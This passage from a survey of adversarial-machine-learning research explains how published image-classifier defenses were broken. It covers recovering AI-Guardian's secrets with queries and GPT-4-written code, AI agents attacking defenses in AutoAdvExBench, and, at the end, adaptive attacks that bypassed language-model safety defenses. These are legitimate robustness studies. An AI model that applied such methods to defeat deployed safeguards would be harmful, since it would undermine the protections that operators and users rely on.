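| Detector based on two properties of natural images | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The first result required a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. For k-WTA, the group had removed the kind of attack known to break it, to see whether A³ would find another way. It did, though the result was slightly weaker.

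These results answer part of the objection by Tramèr and colleagues. Software can choose and tune an attack if its library contains the necessary parts, but A³ cannot invent missing parts. Yao and colleagues expected experts to keep inventing them.

### AI-Guardian and the code GPT-4 wrote

A language model can write a new attack from a description instead of choosing from a library of existing attacks. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, tested this on AI-Guardian, a defense with a claimed robustness of 98% that had just appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

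AI-Guardian depends on three secrets: a mask that selects some pixels, a pattern that fills them, and a reshuffled list of labels. The defender trains the network to classify ordinary images correctly, but to give the reshuffled label when the pattern is present. If the list changes 3 to 7, the network labels a plain 3 as "3" and a 3 with the pattern as "7". To classify an image, the defender adds the pattern, runs the network and translates the label back. An attacker who knows only the public network makes adversarial examples for images without the pattern, and these should fail once the defender adds it.

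The designers argued that an attacker would have to break into the server to learn the pattern. Carlini recovered all three secrets with queries and the public network:

1. To find the mask, he submitted a black image and then 784 images with one white pixel each. If a white pixel did not change the logits, the pattern must have covered it.
2. To find the list of labels, he ran a short attack on the public network for every pair of classes. The network had learned to switch from 3 to 7 when it saw the pattern, so this change was much easier to cause than the others.
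3. To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess by gradient descent until his copy of the defense gave the same logits as the real one. This step could reuse the answers from the first.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models. Once the secrets were known, an ordinary attack on the designers' own model reached its target class 92% of the time at an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.25 and lowered accuracy to 0%. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

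GPT-4 wrote all the code, usually in under a minute per request. Carlini supplied the ideas, including several that failed. For example, he first tried to recover the pattern without knowing the list of labels. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code such as training loops, but it did make them in more complicated algorithms. Carlini fixed simple bugs by hand. GPT-4 repeated errors he had already corrected and never asked for clarification when an instruction was unclear. He had no doubt he could have written the attack faster himself.

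Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because he thought it was obviously insecure. According to the original paper, attacks that could change each pixel by 2.0, twice the full range from black to white, succeeded less than 30% of the time, a clear sign of a faulty test. On MNIST, one attack's success rate fell from 20% to less than 10% when the limit was raised from 0.75 to 1.0. Reviewers could have noticed both problems without running any code, and Carlini suggested that conferences improve their review process.

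### Collecting 75 defenses

In the AI-Guardian experiment, a leading expert directed the model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defenses without such help. Its benchmark consists of 24 exercises and 51 implementations of published defenses.

To find the published defenses, the group started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The group then hand-picked 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They left out most variants of adversarial training because an attack on one would probably work on the rest.

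Most of the 211 did not run even after a few hours of work, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The group got the defenses from 46 papers working, including defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, k-WTA and Sabre. Some papers describe several defenses or have several implementations, so the total was 51.

The 24 exercises come from a self-study course on testing robustness. They are also based on published defenses, but the course rewrites the code to be as short and clear as possible. In real research code, the weak point may be hidden among a thousand unrelated lines.

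For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the limit. The attack succeeds if it lowers the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images. For example, if a classifier gets 90% of the unaltered images right, its accuracy on the altered ones has to fall below 45%.

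This criterion is easy to check, but a perfect score is out of reach because some of the defenses work. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half of its normal accuracy under AutoAttack, so an agent that matched AutoAttack would still fail on this defense. The share of all defenses that agents break therefore understates the share of breakable defenses that they can break.

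### The agent's four stages

When the group simply gave a model the paper and code and asked for an attack, it never succeeded, even with eight attempts per defense. Letting the model run its code and fix the errors up to 30 times broke at most three defenses. The group then built an agent that works in four stages, with tools for editing files and running code. The numbers show how many of the 51 real defenses Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through each stage:

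1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defended model's class probabilities (31).
2. Make this function differentiable, for instance by replacing a filter that has no gradient (22).
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient leads toward adversarial examples (13).
4. Extend FGSM to an attack with many steps (11).

Half of the 40 failures happened in the first stage, before the agent began attacking. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have.

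Later failures had more to do with the defenses themselves. In one case, the model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels. This made the gradient nonzero, so the function looked differentiable, but the gradient gave no information about how to fool the classifier. When a defense's gradient masking was still in place at the last stage, the model never found the right fix.

### Exercises and real code

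The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, reports higher scores for newer models. The table also includes Sonnet 3.7's results from the March version.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test that used only exercises would not have shown most of this difference. The exact figure for Sonnet 3.5 is uncertain because the March version lists the number of real defenses it broke as 6 in one place and 9 in another, but either number is far below its score on the exercises.

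The models may have seen published attacks on some of these defenses during training. The group doubted that this helped much, because adding the attack paper to the model's instructions did not noticeably raise its success rate. Newer models may make better use of such a paper, so this result is weak evidence about them.

### Newer agents

All these models are now well behind the best current ones, and nobody seems to have published 2026 results on the benchmark. In March 2026, its public collection of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Sonnet 3.7.

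Results on related tasks suggest that current agents would do considerably better. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. With standard protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The tasks require understanding unfamiliar code, which was the main obstacle in 2025, but they don't require finding a useful gradient.

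*ARMOR++* (2026) is closer to the subject. It uses one model to interpret each image and another to adjust and combine known attacks on deepfake detectors as the attacks run. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents found attack algorithms against language models that outperformed published ones.

### What cheap attacks would change

In the March 2025 experiments, an attempt to break one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, designers could run an agent after every change to a defense instead of once before submission. They would probably get better results than the benchmark suggests, because they already have a working copy of their code and know how to call it. This removes much of the work in the first stage, where half of Sonnet 3.7's failures occurred.

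Reviewers would benefit more from automatic attacks if designers also supplied code that runs. *AutoAdvExBench* could run fewer than a quarter of the defenses it selected, and a reviewer is unlikely to spend several hours getting each submission to work. A conference could require a working container (a package with the code and all the software it needs) and run the same attack agent on every defense.

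Reviewers can check a successful attack without understanding how the agent found it, but they must also confirm that the agent attacked the right model. According to the benchmark's paper, some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not always refute the published defense.

Some automated tools look for faulty tests as well as adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026) checks a model for signs of masked gradients before attacking it, partly by comparing white-box and black-box attacks. Its experiments used ten models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that mostly excludes models without usable gradients, so the results are a weak test of whether the checks would catch a defense like distillation.

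### When the agent fails

An agent's failure to break a defense is much weaker evidence than its success. No agent in the March 2025 study produced a working attack on the defense by Pang and colleagues that gives each class a fixed center, yet AutoAttack had broken it completely in 2020. The best agent lowered the accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere only from 85.2% to 83.7%, although adaptive attacks had already broken that defense in 2024. Sonnet 3.7 broke the first and third versions of Sabre, but no agent lowered the second version's accuracy below 99.2%.

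A designer who reports such a failure should therefore report how far the agent got. If the agent never produced a working gradient, its failure provides no evidence about the defense's robustness. The failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the same agent can break a similar defense that has a known weakness.

An attack's success also depends on how long it can run. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, A³ reduced the accuracy of k-WTA with adversarial training to 63.56% when Yao and colleagues gave each attack at most a few seconds per image, and to 17.70% when they allowed 30 seconds.

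## What the cases share and why the cycle repeats

For most of the defenses that failed, adversarial examples still existed, but the designers' own attack did not find them. The table compares ten such defenses and gives approximate delays, measured from when each defense appeared.

| Defense | What it changed | Attack it withstood | Why that attack failed | What worked instead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
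| Defensive distillation | Soft labels, high training temperature | JSMA, FGSM | Saturated softmax | Dividing the logits by T, a loss on the logits, a substitute network | Under two months after its presentation |
| Detector networks | Added a detector | Attacks on the classifier alone | Nobody aimed at the detector | Attacking both networks together | About a year or less |
| Thermometer encoding | Turned each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | An attack designed for the encoding | No useful derivative | BPDA | Broken before the conference |
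| Random resizing and padding | Random size and position | An attack on a fixed set of positions | Overfitted to that set | EOT | Broken before the conference |
| k-WTA | Kept only the k largest activations | Standard gradient attacks | Output jumps, so gradients mislead | Estimating the slope from many points | Two years at most |
| DiffPure | Added noise, then removed it | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | Inaccurate gradients | Exact gradients (a partial break) | About four years |
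| AAA | Altered the displayed scores | Square Attack | Scores pointed the wrong way | Changing direction when stuck | About four years |
| AI-Guardian | Secret pattern and labels | Attacks that lacked the secrets | The pattern undid them | Recovering the secrets with queries | Same year |
| Sabre | Filtered image frequencies | The designers' own test | Bug in the code | Correcting one line | Same year |
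| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Combined several resolutions and layers | AutoAttack | Randomness and the median masked gradients | Adaptive attacks | Same year |

The time a defense goes unbroken is a poor guide to its strength. AAA went about four years without a published break, apparently because nobody had tried a small change to an existing attack. DiffPure, which still has some robustness, lasted as long because attacking it properly takes a lot of computation.

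The failures also had different causes. Distillation, thermometer encoding and k-WTA masked their gradients, so even a careful run of the usual attack would have failed. The ensemble by Pang and colleagues had usable gradients, but its designers stopped their attack after ten steps. Sabre's high accuracy came from a bug. The smallest change that makes an attack succeed usually shows which fault is present. If the attack only needs more steps, the test was weak, and if it only needs a corrected line of code, the test was broken. If it needs a different loss, a stand-in for the gradient or a substitute model, the defense was probably masking its gradients. AutoAttack catches many weak tests and publishing the code lets others find bugs, but getting past masked gradients may require an attacker who understands the defense.

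Attackers make mistakes too; the first attack on stochastic activation pruning was faulty because it used a weakened copy of the defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) recommends saving adversarial images to disk and testing them with a separate script that contains only the original defense. This test would have caught the mistake.

### One success is enough

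A robust model has to classify every allowed version of an image correctly, so an attacker needs to find only one that it gets wrong. If each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8 brightness levels in either direction, each can take up to 17 values, which gives up to about 10^3,780 allowed images. A search that finds no adversarial example still leaves nearly all of these images unchecked.

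Cullen and colleagues describe most defenses as best responses to particular attacks, and say an attacker can defeat such a defense by finding one route the defender overlooked. The exchange was less orderly than their short history of the field suggests. Papernot and colleagues circulated defensive distillation in 2015, before Kurakin and colleagues published their iterative attack, but Cullen and colleagues present distillation as an answer to multi-step versions of FGSM. Many designers started from a general idea about robustness and then tested their defenses against whatever attacks were available.

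Cryptographers face the same imbalance, since a cipher also has to withstand every attacker, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) noted that cryptographers took about six years to arrive at AES, a standard cipher that he called "basically perfect", whereas machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses against adversarial examples that undergraduates could break.

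A likely reason for the difference is that a cipher designer can choose almost any function that is hard to reverse without the key. A classifier designer needs a function that agrees with people about what a cat looks like, and nobody can write that function down. The imbalance explains why tests mislead designers, but not why the networks are weak.

### Who chooses last

A defense's success rate also depends on whether the attacker or the defender chooses last. Suppose there are two attacks and two defenses, and each defense stops one of the attacks. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeed.

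| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 5% | 95% |
| Defense B | 90% | 10% |

With the same defenses and attacks, the attacker's success rate depends on which side chooses last. If the attacker chooses last, Attack 2 succeeds against Defense A 95% of the time and Attack 1 succeeds against Defense B 90% of the time, so the defender's better choice is B and the attacker succeeds 90% of the time. If the defender chooses last, it uses A against Attack 1 and B against Attack 2. The attacker's better choice is then Attack 2, which succeeds 10% of the time.

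A designer who tests a new defense only against published attacks already knows those attacks when choosing the defense. Once the paper appears, attackers can design new attacks against that defense, and the measured attack success rate can rise from 10% toward 90% even if every result was calculated correctly.

The defender could also choose secretly at random for each image. If the defender chooses A 47% of the time, each attack succeeds 50% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. But this assumes the attacker must pick one of the two attacks. EOT looks for a single image that works against most of the random choices, which in effect adds a third column to the table.

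In some real contests, the defender can respond after the attacker moves. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that any fixed method of attack produces a particular distribution of inputs, and that a defender who sees samples from it can train against them. Spam filtering works somewhat like this, with both sides updating repeatedly. They argue that some of the detectors broken in 2017 might have been useful in such a contest, and that clearer rules might have prevented that round of refutations. However, the papers on those detectors rarely specified which kind of contest the detectors were meant for, and a defender who reacts to an attack has usually already been harmed by it.

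Some defenses adapt to each image as it arrives, so that they respond after the attacker has acted. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly more robust than a fixed defense, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect while making it slower. Responding last helps only if the attacker cannot predict the response, but the defender fixes the rule for adapting in advance, so an attacker who knows the rule can work out the response before sending the image.

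### What publication rewards

Researchers have little to gain from breaking their own defenses. After he and others had broken the thirteen defenses, Carlini wrote *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), which describes a researcher who has spent six months building a defense. If that researcher finds an attack that works, there is no paper, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini argues that strong attacks take time, and that few people will spend it when reviewers don't ask them to. He doesn't accuse anyone of planning a bad test.

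Reviewers may not notice the gap. By Carlini's account, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving 50 to 100 submissions on defenses, and there were too few experts to review them all. He also thought reviewers rejected papers with modest claims about narrow threat models in favor of papers that claimed to stop everything.

This is one insider's opinion, and some evidence complicates it. Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, so most of the designers had made an effort to test their defenses. Selection can fill conferences with broken defenses even when researchers are honest and fairly competent. Suppose researchers build 100 defenses, of which 5 work, and their own tests expose 80% of the 95 that don't. They abandon those 76 and submit the other 19 along with the 5 that work. If all 24 are published, 79% of the published defenses are broken. If the tests expose 95% of the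 failures instead, about half are still broken.

These numbers are invented, but they show why better testing after 2018 did not quickly lead to a literature of working defenses. When few proposed defenses work, tests with even a small error rate will pass many that don't.

The evidence that few people do the refuting is firmer. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. All 18 findings came from three papers that Carlini and Wagner co-wrote. Carlini also co-wrote attacks on eight of the ten defenses in the table at the start of this section. Those are prominent cases, so his share of all refutations is probably lower. Uesato and colleagues also reached similar conclusions about several defenses independently.

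Researchers publish far more papers than a small group can check. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, Carlini put the literature on adversarial machine learning at over 1,000 papers and growing by more than one a day. When Carlini and colleagues assembled *AutoAdvExBench*, their filters found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. The studies of distillation, the ten detectors, the ICLR 2018 defenses and the later thirteen together cover 33 defenses. Most published defenses have probably never faced an independent attack designed for them.

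Conferences also do little to help critics. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that the largest conferences generally cannot force a retraction or attach a correction. Reviewers have a few weeks to examine a paper, but finding and demonstrating a deep flaw often takes longer. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade.

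Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a published critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist had received only 2% as many citations as the paper itself. That is weak evidence of neglect, because the critique added to the paper's explanation without overturning its main result. Conferences do accept refutations. Athalye and colleagues presented theirs at ICML, and Carlini and Wagner presented their attack at the same IEEE symposium that had featured distillation a year earlier. But both papers offered new methods, and someone who breaks a single defense with known methods has less to offer a conference.

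This may be changing slightly. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced an experimental official track for reproducibility studies at the 2026 conference. Such a track would help with some failures, but rerunning Sabre's original code would have reproduced the wrong result, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues also want a track for critiques.

### Features that people cannot see

Better incentives would expose failures sooner, but they would not make the defended networks robust. Researchers disagree about what in the networks or their data keeps producing adversarial examples.

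Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average of

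min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)

is also positive, so that the feature still agrees with the label after the worst allowed perturbation. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. It helps classify ordinary images, but the attacker can reverse it. A feature that averages +2 and −2 would survive the same shift. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, because it measures only how well they predict the label.

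To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and pick a new class at random, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

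The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images from each class were given the label of one other class, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

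This theory accounts for several facts about the defenses. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar features from similar data. Filters and masked gradients fail because the network behind them still depends on fragile features. Robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary images because they give up information that is useful when nobody attacks.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. New networks they trained on such examples reached only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy in the two versions of the experiment, about the same as guessing. Randomly cropping, rotating or recoloring the examples returned 85.7%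 of them to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

To see how common such bugs are, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They counted an adversarial example as close to a pure bug if its effect on the copies' output was less than a tenth of the effect of substituting an image from the target class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful examples met this standard at a perturbation limit of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the figure at 8/255 was 36.6%. Bugs therefore seem to matter most when the limit is small compared with what the network can withstand. The measure assumes that only features transfer between networks, so it cannot identify a blind spot that all the copies share.

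Researchers also dispute whether robust and non-robust features can be separated at all. Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features of a robust network, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, their network had 42.2% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6% at 8/255.

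*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural ones are. According to Crawford and colleagues, the paper took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. They attribute the gap to the attempt to put robust features into a dataset, because ordinary training on the new images produces non-robust features again. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible reason: a non-robust feature may respond to a small part of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so it could not be removed from the images without also removing the animal.

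### More data than ordinary learning needs

Another theory is that robust classifiers exist but researchers don't have enough data to find them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple statistical model, robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of network.

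An artificial example with two classes of 10,000-pixel pictures shows how this can happen. In one class, each pixel averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Every pixel in both classes also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes one training picture as a template, multiplies it by a new picture pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it puts the new picture in the template's class. The learner is right more than 99.9% of the time because it combines weak evidence from 10,000 pixels.

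In this example, a template made from one training picture is enough to classify unaltered pictures accurately. But if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.5, the attack succeeds almost every time, because the template is mostly noise and every noisy value gives the attacker another way to shift the total. If the learner averages ten training pictures instead, most of the noise cancels, and more than 99% of the attacked pictures keep their correct label.

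Extra photographs made CIFAR-10 networks clearly more robust, which partly supports the theory. But *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed depends on how the data is distributed, so a proof for one statistical model doesn't establish how many photographs are required.

Synthetic images help even when the generator has seen only the original training set, so some of the shortage must come from how training uses the existing data rather than from how much information the data contains.

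### High-dimensional geometry

The most pessimistic theory is that adversarial examples follow from the number of pixels. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which the data lies on high-dimensional spheres. They proved that the average distance from a point to the nearest error has an upper limit, which depends on the error rate but is the same for every model.

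If a classifier on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions misclassifies about one point in a million, at least half of all points lie within about 0.21 of a misclassified point, however the errors are arranged. For comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 50,000 dimensions, the 0.21 shrinks to 0.02. In high dimensions, nearly every point of a sphere is close to any region that is not extremely small.

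*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate its theorem for images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. If the classifier assigns a class less than half of all possible images, then a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

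1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U equals 1, and changing images by a distance of at most 1 can fool the classifier on at least 99.3% of them.

Real image classes are much more concentrated than that. If each of the 3,072 color values in a class of CIFAR-10 images stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2^3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for ε below about 26. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network needed only 0.33. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes and found that the space they occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Earlier work had shown that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way, though such concentration doesn't guarantee that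 a robust classifier exists.

The same study still found that attacks get easier with more pixels. The group shrank photographs to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the content, and larger images needed less distortion. The extra distortion needed for a targeted attack also shrank as images got larger. Both results fit the geometric theory, but also the older argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks' architecture is responsible.

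People recognize most of the images that fool networks, which is also evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable. However, some adversarial examples seem to mislead people who see them only briefly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the geometry as a warning and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Robust accuracy has risen since 2017 through training on adversarial examples and adding images, while the number of pixels stayed the same, so the rise also fits the theories about features and data better than the geometric ones.

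### Whether small perturbations matter

Some critics think the field has repeatedly failed to solve a problem that few attackers would pose. In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable and found no convincing case.

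The best-known example in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is the stop sign. Researchers often motivated their work by imagining an attacker who alters a sign imperceptibly to make a self-driving car crash. But the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because the viewers want the attack to succeed and don't mind visible changes. A malware author can rewrite the whole program and has no reason to start from a random file and change a few features.

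*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) likewise cites abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. If so, breaking one more defense on CIFAR-10 may have little effect on anyone's security.

The criticism is strong against papers that promise to protect cars or malware detectors. It is weaker against work that studies robustness for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues also value robustness as a measure of how differently people and machines make decisions. A classifier that beats people on ordinary images can do worse than random guessing under attack, and its accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal this.

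Newer products also provide the kind of case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. People now ask AI models about pictures and trust the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the perturbation in an attack on such a model has to be invisible, because a user who noticed it would have a reason to doubt the answer. They accept that simpler methods often work in other settings, so their example narrows Gilmer and colleagues' criticism but does not refute it.

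### Failure as normal progress

Repeated refutation may be a sign of a healthy young science. Schaeffer and colleagues describe science as a cycle of discovery and refinement. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) compared adversarial example research to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis. By 2022, Carlini thought researchers who tried hard had become very good at testing defenses, and he was surprised by how well certified defenses worked on ImageNet.

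Early failures have also sometimes led researchers to give up on good ideas. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* points out that both PGD training and its faster one-step version revived approaches that others had wrongly dismissed.

But normal progress should also produce new mistakes, and many of the mistakes were old. Carlini wrote in 2020 that the thirteen defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, and that some of their papers had argued at length that the defenses did not mask gradients. The inaccurate gradients in tests of DiffPure were a newer problem, but the gradient masking in Ensemble Everything Everywhere was an old one. The optimistic view fits attacks, tests and adversarial training well, but fits most other defenses poorly.

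Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, fear that the next decade will be worse. Researchers studying image classifiers had a clear task, a fixed perturbation limit and an accuracy figure that anyone could check. For language models, "harmful" output has no formal definition, the attacker can write almost anything, and researchers often rely on another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Companies may also change a model without notice, so others cannot repeat a test.

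Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. Their adaptive attacks bypassed twelve language-model defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack with typical methods, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. They also consider the view that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They recommend separating demonstrations of real harm, which can be valuable without a precise definition of success, from scientific studies, which need a narrow problem with a measurable answer.
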